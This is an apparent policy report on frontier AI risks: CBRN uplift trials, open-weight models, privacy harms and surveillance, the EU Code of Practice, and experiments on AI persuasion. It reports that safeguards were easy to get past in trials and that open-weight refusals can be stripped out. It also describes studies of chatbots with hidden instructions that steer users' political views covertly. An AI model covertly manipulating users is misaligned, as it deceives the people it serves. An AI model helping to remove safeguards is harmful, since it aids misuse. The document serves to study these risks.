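The size of an AI system's uplift, the extra ability it gives a person, depends on which other tools the tester chooses for comparison, known as the baseline. Suppose that 20 out of 100 novices pass a planning test with the help of a new model. The other numbers in this table are invented too:

| Baseline | Novices who pass, out of 100 | Apparent uplift from the new model |
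|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 5 | 15 more pass, four times as many |
| Last year's model | 18 | 2 more pass |
| Human expert as adviser | 40 | None; 20 fewer pass |

A regulator could use the same test to call the model dangerous, harmless or a poor substitute for a scientist, depending on the baseline. A search engine is the right baseline for judging how much AI as a whole has changed the danger. Last year's model is the right baseline for judging what a single release adds, and an expert is the right one for judging whether AI can replace someone an attacker would struggle to recruit.

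Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large cumulative change. If ten successive releases each add two passes, no single release looks important, but the total rises from 5 to 25. Anthropic avoids this by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measures risk against the open models already available, so its baseline shifts as new models are released. The company compared Beam, an open-weight model released in November 2026, with 12 other open models. Beam scored highest, at 61%, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, while the median expert biologist scored below 31% on questions in their own area. Reflection AI still judged Beam's contribution to biological weapons "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", because similar models could already be downloaded.

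That argument is reasonable for Beam alone, because withholding it might have changed little. But if every developer argues this way, no release will ever count as raising the risk. California's SB 53, which covers "expert-level assistance" with these weapons, partly prevents this because developers cannot cite a rival's chatbot as a defence.

### The case for alarm

The argument that AI raises the risk of attacks with these weapons rests on four claims: AI now supplies knowledge that only specialists used to have, lack of knowledge is what has held attackers back, some people want to cause mass deaths, and the safeguards on AI models fail or can be removed. The claim that lack of knowledge has held attackers back is the most disputed, because better advice would make little difference if they would still fail for lack of materials, equipment or practical skill.

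The claim about knowledge has the best support. Anthropic reports that within a year, Claude went from scoring below world-class experts to comfortably beating them on a test of solving laboratory problems in virology. The experts had answered questions in their own specialities. But the test measures a model's knowledge, which a novice may not be able to use.

### What the trials found

Researchers test this by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet. In an early trial of 100 people, OpenAI found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review also covers an early exercise by the research organisation RAND, which found no significant difference between the two groups in how viable their attack plans were. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025)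 credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with running such a trial, which had eight to ten people in each group.

Two larger studies appeared in February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks.

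| Study | Participants and task | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices; biology problems, up to 13 hours each | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices; laboratory tasks that model making a virus | Internet only | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts; written plans in all four CBRN fields | Internet search | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |
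| Reflection AI | 20 novices; written plan, five hours | Another open-weight model | Median score of zero in both groups |

In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores available. The AI models often did better alone than with the novices, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

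Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus, switched off the models' safety filters and gave participants no human help. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. At growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

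This is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it does not rule out a smaller one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, set a strict test for "material" uplift. The improvement in plans had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised an existing one. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

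The experts also rated the AI's teaching as expert-level in between 19% and 69% of cases, depending on the field, so good teaching often did not lead to a materially better plan. The nuclear task was about smuggling material, so its result is not evidence about bomb design. After the radiological result, the developer added training and filters, and the result of a repeat test no longer exceeded the threshold. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

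Reflection AI's trial is the weakest of the four. The average score was higher with the rival model, Kimi K3, but one person earned about 85% of that group's points. No group used only a search engine, so the trial could not measure how much either model helps beyond what a search engine provides. The low scores suggest that neither model made novices competent in an afternoon.

### Materials, equipment and practical skill

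Sceptics base much of their argument on "tacit knowledge", the skill that people acquire through laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Hong and colleagues' trial seems to support them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because techniques are easier to learn by watching.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the trial's records for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND. One task began with a planning step done entirely on a computer. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having completed this step correctly, of whom 12 (21%) went on to succeed in the laboratory. According to the participants' notebooks, only 29 had used a workable plan, and the success rate among those 29 was 41%.

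Much of what looked like clumsiness was therefore bad planning, and the models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41% figure may overstate the participants' practical skill, since people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. But the reanalysis seriously weakens the use of this trial to show that the need for hands-on skill will stop novices.

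Jia, Bostock and Mak, also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection. Their view deserves attention because they have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but it is expert opinion rather than measurement.

Weak experimental judgement still limits AI agents. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria. One-sentence hints helped, which suggests that the agents often had the knowledge but didn't see that it applied. An attacker without training would struggle to supply such hints.

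None of the four trials tested whether people could obtain materials and equipment. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory, which removes what may be the largest obstacle for a lone attacker. Equipment alone is probably not enough. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks failed, although it killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Making these weapons is hard, but the cult also lacked some of the knowledge it needed, and a good adviser might have corrected some of its mistakes.

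The sceptics are probably right that most novices would still fail today. They have less reason to assume this will last, because novices fail partly because of bad advice, and the advice is improving. Controls on materials don't depend on how good the advice is. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request, although Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points to gaps in American screening rules.

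### Intent, and what outsiders can't check

In an October 2025 speech, MI5's head, Ken McCallum, said that terrorists were trying to use AI for propaganda, scouting targets and weapons research. "Weapons research" could mean anything from a homemade gun to a nerve agent, so his statement is evidence that terrorists are interested in AI, but not that they are plotting a CBRN attack.

Gounder reported that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of scientists using Claude for biological research that worried the company, which blocked the conversations. The cases don't prove that the scientists intended harm, because the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. But the four trials above tested only novices, and trained scientists need much less help. A model that saves an expert months could therefore matter more than one that gives a beginner a slightly better plan.

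Outsiders can check very little of this. Britain's public risk register gives a band for how likely an attack is, but not the intelligence on who might attempt one. According to ASIS, the International AI Safety Report warns that people who study how AI could assist with weapons, or publish their results, may inadvertently break national security laws or treaties. Reflection AI left important items out of its scoring guide in case the guide helped an attacker.

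This secrecy is mostly justified, but it means the public can't tell whether officials are calm because they have looked hard and found few plots, or because they have little information.

### Safeguards before proof

Developers have had to decide whether to add safeguards before the evidence was clear. Claude Opus 4 was one of the models that got extra safeguards in 2025 as a precaution. Anthropic added them because, after the tests described in its *System card* (2025), it could not rule out that the model provided the level of uplift that the company's policy treats as dangerous.

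Under this approach, a developer applies safeguards when it cannot show that a model is safe, without waiting for proof that it is dangerous. Whether governments should adopt precaution as a general rule is a separate question. For a company, precaution is a fairly small burden because the safeguards restrict a small part of what the model does and the company can relax them later.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. The higher one covers helping stronger groups, such as a moderately funded team with expert backing, make new weapons that could cause far more damage than COVID-19.

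Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview crossed the lower threshold. It applied filters that block dangerous requests in real time, and judged the remaining risk "very low but not negligible". It concluded that the model fell short of the higher threshold. More than a dozen experts had tested the model and given it a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. None gave it a 4, the mark for insights that only a world-leading specialist could offer.

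Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, described the judgement about new weapons as "much less clear" than before. Anthropic judged that the later 5.1 models could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known weapon but could not replace rare experts.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, questions whether the tests pushed the 5.1 models hard enough. It estimates that on one biological design task, the human competitors had two to ten times the model's resources. If so, the test could understate what the model can do. Outside criticism of this kind is valuable because Anthropic sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether its own product has passed.

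### Models that anyone can download

Filters work only while the developer runs the model. Would-be weapon makers and cyber criminals can both remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer can't withdraw their copies or see how they use them.

Reflection AI tested how often 13 open models, including its own model, Beam, refused 398 high-risk biology requests. Beam refused about 65%. Only Muse Glimmer refused more, at 77%, and ten of the others refused 36% or fewer. The tests used the models as released, but a determined attacker would first modify the model to remove its refusals, so refusals mainly stop casual or impulsive misuse.

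Developers of open models should therefore test them on the assumption that someone will remove the safeguards, whereas developers of closed models can test the model and its safeguards together. Judging a new model's risk against that of earlier open models is also most dangerous for open releases, because each one permanently raises the baseline for the next. For this reason, some proposals would control the release itself.

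University laboratories can inspect open models and use them cheaply, and the models make science less dependent on a few companies. The weapons risk remains, but these benefits make a blanket ban hard to justify while the measured uplift is small.

### Specialised biological models

Some AI tools learn from DNA or protein data instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to design new molecules. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of when models refuse biology questions, notes that concern about weapons has recently widened from chatbots to include these tools. A design tool could let an expert make something that does not yet exist, whereas a chatbot might let more people attempt something already known.

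The best-known example comes from the Arc Institute, an American research centre. Its Evo 2 model, trained on about nine trillion units of DNA, produced complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria (Igiogbe, 2026, *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?*). Researchers built the most promising designs, some of which produced new virus particles. The original virus can't infect humans.

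The novelty of the designs is disputed. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), by a blogger with academic experience of such viruses, argues that the researchers had trained the model so heavily on close relatives of one virus that it mostly produced variations on that virus. This is a strong reason not to treat the experiment as evidence that AI can design a human pandemic. The blogger still wants researchers to stop this line of work before it makes that possible.

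According to Bengio and colleagues, 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source, so about one top tool in seven is both risky and free to copy. Only 3% of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. Many come from university groups, which rarely have the kind of safety team that a large AI company employs.

### The cost of blocking too much

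Vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions as people who want to make a biological weapon. The commentator thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5 sent a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions to a weaker model.

Attackers are so rare that most of the questions even an accurate filter blocks will come from innocent people. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions a day, and ten come from people planning harm. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 3% of the rest will stop nine dangerous questions and about 30,000 legitimate ones. Beam refused 2.8% of harmless biology questions, close to the 3% in this example.

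Blocking those 30,000 questions may be justified if one of the nine would have led to a pandemic, but may not be if all nine people would have failed anyway. The filter's value therefore depends on the disputed claim about knowledge and practical skill. Blocking also slows the people who develop vaccines and tests, which a country would need in an attack or a natural outbreak.

Anthropic's response is to exempt vetted users from some of the filters. This is better than restricting every biologist, but it works only if the vetting checks people's intentions as well as their qualifications, since the users in Anthropic's five worrying cases were also scientists.

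## Misuse of personal data

Officials disagree about whether misuse of personal data belongs on a list of catastrophic risks. California's legislators left privacy out of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made privacy one of its three main concerns in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and wants a new law to protect it. Officials disagree partly because the term "misuse of personal data" covers four harms that differ in who causes them and how severe they could be.

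### Four harms under one name

Developers train frontier models on large amounts of text and images, some of it about identifiable people who never agreed to its use. The UK government's Chronic Risks Analysis mentions the subject in one sentence, about rising concern over privacy and copyright. Frontier AI spreads this harm to more people because developers want ever more data, but most people lose little when a model is trained on one of their old forum posts.

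A trained model can also reveal private facts, such as an address or phone number that it memorised. It may infer something that nobody wrote down, such as a pregnancy or an illness, from scraps of writing that each look harmless. Developers can reduce the repetition of memorised details by cleaning the training data and filtering answers. Inference is harder to prevent because it relies on the same reasoning that makes a model useful, and models get better at it as they improve.

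AI helps thieves steal large datasets from hospitals, companies or governments, and it also helps them use what they take. Someone with ten million stolen medical files once had to search them by keyword or pay people to read them. A model can read them all, compare them with other stolen data and pick out the serving soldiers. It could also put names to anonymised records, such as the genetic and health information that UK Biobank holds on half a million volunteers, by matching them with facts that people have published about themselves. Data can also change hands without a theft. When the genetics company 23andMe, which has sold over 12 million DNA kits, filed for bankruptcy in 2025, some people warned its customers to delete their data.

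Finally, states and firms can use personal data to watch people. The Joint Committee heard about AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and about systems that recognise faces in public places without consent. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that British public bodies already use AI to detect benefit fraud, predict crime and identify people in public in real time. Most of these uses need only narrow tools, so they are evidence about AI in general more than about frontier models.

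### The cost of watching everyone

Frontier AI makes it cheap to read the messages that surveillance collects. Governments have been able to collect huge numbers of messages for decades, but they never had enough staff to read them.

In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people full time to watch a country of about 16 million. At the same ratio, Britain would need about 400,000 officers, who would cost £16 billion a year at £40,000 each. If a model could read and summarise one person's messages for a penny a day, reading everybody's would cost about £256 million a year, less than a sixtieth as much. The penny is an invented figure, but the model would still cost less than the officers unless the real price were more than about 60 times higher.

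A large human force also has members who leak, refuse orders or warn their friends. A developer can train its model to refuse such work, but a government could run an open-weight model and remove the refusals.

A state still has to get hold of the messages, which encryption makes harder, and models make mistakes. But mistakes would not necessarily stop a state from using such a system. If one wrongly flagged 1% of Britain's population, or about 700,000 people, a democratic government would probably withdraw it. A repressive government might not mind, because people who fear arbitrary punishment also keep quiet.

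### Could any of this be catastrophic?

The main arguments for and against apply to some of the four harms much better than others.

| Argument | Training data | Revealed or inferred facts | Theft of datasets | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For: it affects huge numbers of people | Yes, but mildly | Yes, but unevenly | Yes | Yes |
| For: nobody can undo it | Partly | Yes, once published | Yes | Partly |
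| For: it enables repression or blackmail | No | As a tool | Yes | Yes |
| Against: it causes no direct deaths | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Not under a violent government |
| Against: existing law covers it | Partly | Partly | Weakly | Better for firms than for states |
| Against: the damage builds up slowly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |

The number of people affected is, on its own, a weak argument for treating misuse of personal data as a catastrophic risk. A harm can affect everyone and still be small for each person, as with most use of personal data in AI training. The argument is stronger for harms that are also severe, such as the theft of a medical history or constant monitoring by the state, which can ruin a person's life.

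The argument that misuse of personal data does permanent damage is strongest for genetic data. Unlike a stolen card number, a genome can't be replaced, and it also reveals information about relatives who never took a test. Training on personal data is partly reversible, since a developer can withdraw a model and train another without the disputed data, but the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Surveillance can also stop, but the files usually remain.

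The most serious argument for treating misuse of personal data as a catastrophic risk is that governments can use the data for repression, including mass killing. When Germany occupied the Netherlands, the country's thorough population registers recorded religion. The Nazis murdered about three-quarters of Dutch Jews, a larger share than in Belgium or France, and historians count the registers among the reasons. The officials who compiled them before the war had meant no harm. A database can therefore be harmless for years and become deadly when a different government takes over, which weakens the argument that the damage is always slow.

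There is less evidence for blackmail. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, including personal details a blackmailer would want. No wave of blackmail became public afterwards. That is only mildly reassuring, since successful blackmail stays secret and the hackers had no AI model to sort the files. Blackmail also doesn't have to be widespread to be harmful, because one compromised official in the right job could do more damage than a million leaked records.

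The argument against classing privacy harms as catastrophic is that most of them kill nobody. Distress, lost jobs and discrimination are serious, but if a government called them all catastrophic, the term would no longer distinguish them from a pandemic. This argument is convincing for training data and for most disclosures of personal facts. It is much less convincing for surveillance by a violent state, which leads indirectly to deaths that the state intends.

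Existing law deals with only part of the problem. Sceptics can cite evidence published by UK Parliament, in which one witness argued that developers are subject to data protection law and the Human Rights Act whether they use AI or older statistical methods. This is true, and it is a good reason not to write a separate law for every new tool. But data protection law mostly binds organisations that intend to obey it, so it will not deter a foreign intelligence service, even though it can make a hospital secure its records.

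Laws on state surveillance have a different weakness, because the state can change them. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the Joint Committee in November 2025 that the government's commercial outlook on AI and its new data act had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making", Computer Weekly reported. Carlo also warned of AI-enabled mass surveillance. As a campaigner's description, "decimated" may overstate the change, but the complaint shows why a country can't treat its present law as a permanent safeguard.

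Theft of personal data and state surveillance are the two harms that could plausibly lead to catastrophe, but only if somebody then uses the data to persecute people or coerce a government.

### Where officials put privacy

The UK's Chronic Risks Analysis covers personal data in two entries. The sentence on training data is in the AI entry. The entry on human biological data, listed under biosecurity, warns that countries could enter biological data "arms races" and that some could steal data for their own gain. The document therefore classes its gravest privacy scenarios mainly as biosecurity risks, although it notes that future AI could use biological data to make pathogens more dangerous. It cites existing data protection law and a 2018 code that limits insurers' use of genetic information as safeguards.

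China's standards committee classes risks to personal data as inherent, meaning that they come from defects in the technology. This category fits a model that leaks someone's address, but it fits surveillance poorly, because a surveillance system can do more harm when it works perfectly than when it is faulty.

California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves deaths, serious injuries or property damage, so a loss of privacy alone doesn't qualify, however many people it affects. A separate state law protects consumer privacy, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to assess a privacy disaster as a catastrophic risk.

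The Joint Committee started from people's rights instead of a threshold of harm. After receiving more than 70 written submissions and holding ten hearings, it concluded in September 2026 that existing British law was "patchy and confused". According to the committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), current law applies mainly when somebody uses an AI system, so responsibility falls more on users than on designers. Regulators also have no power to test a system before release or stop its release.

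The committee made 20 recommendations. It wants an AI Bill with stricter duties for riskier systems, and an independent regulator with power to punish wrongdoing. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval in advance. Parliament would ban some uses, including inappropriate profiling and misuse of biometric data, after a public consultation on the details. The committee also wants stronger rules on automated decisions, and it doesn't accept that a decision is meaningfully human just because there is a "human in the loop".

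One recommendation goes well beyond privacy. Rijo reported that the committee would prohibit very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, that risk "widespread and very serious harm", including by evading human control. The committee began with profiling and face recognition but ended up raising the same danger as officials who study catastrophe, though it gave no casualty figure. A ban this broad would need a much clearer definition before anyone could enforce it.

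Ministers had two months to reply. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry, says on its page *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government made no commitments by the deadline.

### The dispute over the EU Code

In the EU, the argument was about whether developers of the most capable models would have to assess risks to fundamental rights, including privacy. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly covers fundamental rights. The Code of Practice was supposed to turn that definition into instructions. Independent experts wrote three drafts for the European Commission's AI Office before the final version.

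The first two drafts of the Code clearly identified large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk that developers should consider, as Meyer (2025) reported in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. The second also introduced a lower tier of "additional risks for consideration". The third, published in March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers could choose to assess, which also included privacy. Only the four risks specified in the final Code remained compulsory, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*.

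The drafters relied on two arguments. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and they seem to have thought most risks to rights did not meet this condition. They also wrote that other laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, dealt with these risks better.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, answered both points in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It argued that a model's reach matters as well as its novelty, because thousands of products may be built on one model and inherit its faults. It also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers, so risks to rights can grow with capability.

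CDT pointed out that regulators decide case by case whether the GDPR applies to a model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to finished systems. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model may have to manage the tool's risks, but it can't retrain the underlying model.

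The draft's first argument on privacy should have separated two kinds of harm, because it is right about only one of them. Small, old models can repeat a memorised phone number, so that risk isn't specific to frontier models. But the ability to infer private facts about millions of people from scattered text does grow with a model's capabilities, and that ability makes mass surveillance cheap.

Moving a risk to the optional list mattered because developers had to define an unacceptable level for each compulsory risk, and outside assessors would examine only the risks that the developer had selected. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups also warned that developers could refuse to share information about optional risks with the companies that build on their models.

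On 25 March 2025, politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a code to narrow what legislators had agreed in a law. They argued that the drafters had confused two legal tests. Advanced capabilities help decide which models the strictest rules cover, but the developer of any covered model must assess all its systemic risks. They were more worried about elections and discrimination than about privacy. Brando Benifei, the letter's first signatory, also suspected pressure from the United States.

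Marietje Schaake, one of the drafters, replied that the letter had strong wording on the law's scope and that the experts looked forward to discussing it as they wrote the final version. The Commission withheld its position until then. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) already contained a partial answer in its preamble, which states that gaps in the Code do not release a developer from its duty to assess systemic risks. This is legally correct, but companies sign a code largely to learn what they have to do, and few would volunteer to do more.

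The final text, the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), is a compromise. Signatories must list possible systemic risks, drawing on a set of examples that includes "privacy and the protection of personal data". They then check each risk against the Act's definition of systemic risk. If a privacy risk meets the definition, they must analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable, as they would for a weapons risk. They can drop it if it does not meet the definition. This check does not apply to the four specified risks.

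Developers therefore must now consider privacy, which was previously optional, though they may still set it aside afterwards. They make that decision themselves, so much depends on how closely the AI Office checks their reasoning. Signatories must also report a serious incident within 15 days if their model led to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that Benifei and a fellow MEP, Michael McNamara, welcomed the compromise as a first level of protection but worried about how it would be implemented.

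### A whole country's health records

The UK government's Chronic Risks Analysis links the growth of biological data to a scenario in which hostile states hack NHS databases "for surveillance and strategic advantage". A similar attack using a frontier model might copy the health records of all 70 million people in the UK without closing hospitals, causing deaths or making any records public.

The theft looks mild when measured by deaths and damage. In California it would not be a catastrophic risk, whatever it cost, because people directed the attack and it involved no CBRN weapon. It killed no one, so its score on the British scale depends more on cost. If warning patients and repairing systems cost £10 a person, the total would be £700 million, which scores 3, "moderate". At £15 a person it would pass £1 billion and score 4. A score of 5 would require more than £140 a person. Public outrage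 and damage to security could raise the final score, but officials rated the register's data-centre attack as only moderate even though it includes stolen customer information.

A human-rights test asks other questions. The three rights at the centre of the Joint Committee's report provide a workable version:

- **Privacy:** the hackers have taken some of the most intimate facts about every person in the country, and nobody can take them back.
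- **Equality:** the harm is unequal. A record of HIV or severe mental illness exposes its owner to far more than a record of a broken arm, and a state could use genetic data to single out a minority.
- **Effective remedy:** patients can't realistically sue a foreign intelligence service, and many would never learn what it had done with their files.

The theft is grave on all three, but the test is bad at ranking harms. There would also be a violation under it if a careless hospital let someone steal a single patient's file, and ministers can't use it to compare 70 million stolen records with a flood that kills 300 people. They can use the count to compare almost anything, but it gives little weight to what was lost here.

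The EU Code would cover this theft under cyber offence, since a model enabled a large, sophisticated attack. Leaving privacy off the Code's compulsory list therefore makes little difference for data theft of this kind. It matters more when a model infers private facts or a company sells surveillance, because neither requires a cyberattack.

Both tests can miss harm that occurs long after an attack. Suppose that ten years later the hostile state searches the records for ministers with a hidden addiction, and uses what it finds during a military crisis. The damage could be enormous, but the officials who scored the original attack would have recorded no deaths and a cost of £700 million.

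## Large-scale manipulation

A government or company that holds personal data can use it to change people's minds as well as to watch them. Experiments published in 2026 show that AI is now better than skilled people at changing minds in typed conversations, but that chatbots have far less influence when people use them for everyday tasks.

### What counts as manipulation

The EU Code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It highlights long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect as particular concerns.

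Manipulation differs from open persuasion, such as a party leaflet, where the audience knows someone is trying to persuade them and can allow for it. It also differs from spreading false information, which people often do by honest mistake. A manipulator can stick to true facts and leave out those that point the other way. Fraud is deceiving people to get their money or property, so it usually leaves a victim who can show a loss.

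The word "distorting" in the Code's definition is hard to interpret. The definition includes persuasion as a method, so a campaign chatbot that openly argued for a tax cut with ten million voters might qualify. One sensible test is whether people would have resisted the message if they had known who was behind it and how the sender had chosen it for them. The Code contains no such test, so developers have to decide for themselves what counts as distorting.

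### Why Europe lists it and California does not

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to society as a whole, and the AI Office's Code lists democracy and the rule of law among the things its drafters wanted to protect. A risk can qualify as systemic without causing deaths, so the listing of manipulation alongside weapons does not mean that the drafters thought it equally deadly. The lawmakers who objected to the Code's third draft were especially worried about elections.

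California's SB 53 requires physical harm or property damage for a risk to count as catastrophic, and a manipulated election might cause neither. The law's list of conduct doesn't cover persuading voters either, because that is not a crime when a human does it. A state law against persuasive AI would also invite a First Amendment challenge, since the amendment strongly protects political speech.

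### What a catastrophe would require

For AI persuasion to put into power a government that most voters would otherwise have rejected, it would have to work better than human persuasion does now, reach many people, and have an effect that lasted until they voted. Opposing messages would also have to fail to cancel it out.

A chatbot's total effect on an election depends on how many voters it reaches, how many of them it persuades, and whether the persuasion lasts. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot talks to one voter in ten and changes how 20% of them plan to vote, and a quarter of those changes last until election day. Its side gains half a percentage point of the vote, before accounting for any response from opponents. That would decide a very close election but would not change the result of most elections.

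### AI against debate champions

The best evidence on persuasive skill is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI, Oxford and other universities. In its four experiments, 6,923 people had almost 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a British policy proposal. They then chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, without knowing which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

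The human experts included 56 debaters and 19 canvassers. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. To help them, the researchers let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising company and had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

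| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

As coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

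AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI as slow and brief as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were very bad at noticing which claims were false. The danger is hard to remove because users also want a model that explains a subject quickly and fully.

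The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21p and professional canvassers raised it by about 7p.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later. One conversation is therefore a poor way to change a country's opinions permanently, but fading matters much less if the conversation takes place just before an election.

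### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that tries to persuade users only when politics comes up in conversation. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

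The researchers then randomly divided the voters into three groups, each of which used a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue, whenever it could do so naturally, against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

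Velez and colleagues treated answers to one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as votes. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, although a more sensitive three-question scale did detect a small effect. A single conversation using open persuasion shifted the vote by 21 points.

Much of the problem was getting the message to people in the covert group. After five weeks, only a third of them had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers added an economics news story and suggested economic topics for conversation, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

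Covert persuasion had a weaker effect partly because some people never received the message, but after the researchers adjusted for this, its effect was still only about a fifth that of open persuasion. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

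The comparison favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. If that effect faded as quickly as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, it would shrink from 21 points to about 3 within months, which is still more than the covert chatbot achieved.

Another result from the same project is more worrying. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They had instructed it to be favourable towards social media with some participants and balanced with others. The favourable version moved opinion about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can evidently work quite well once people are discussing the subject.

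### What this means for elections

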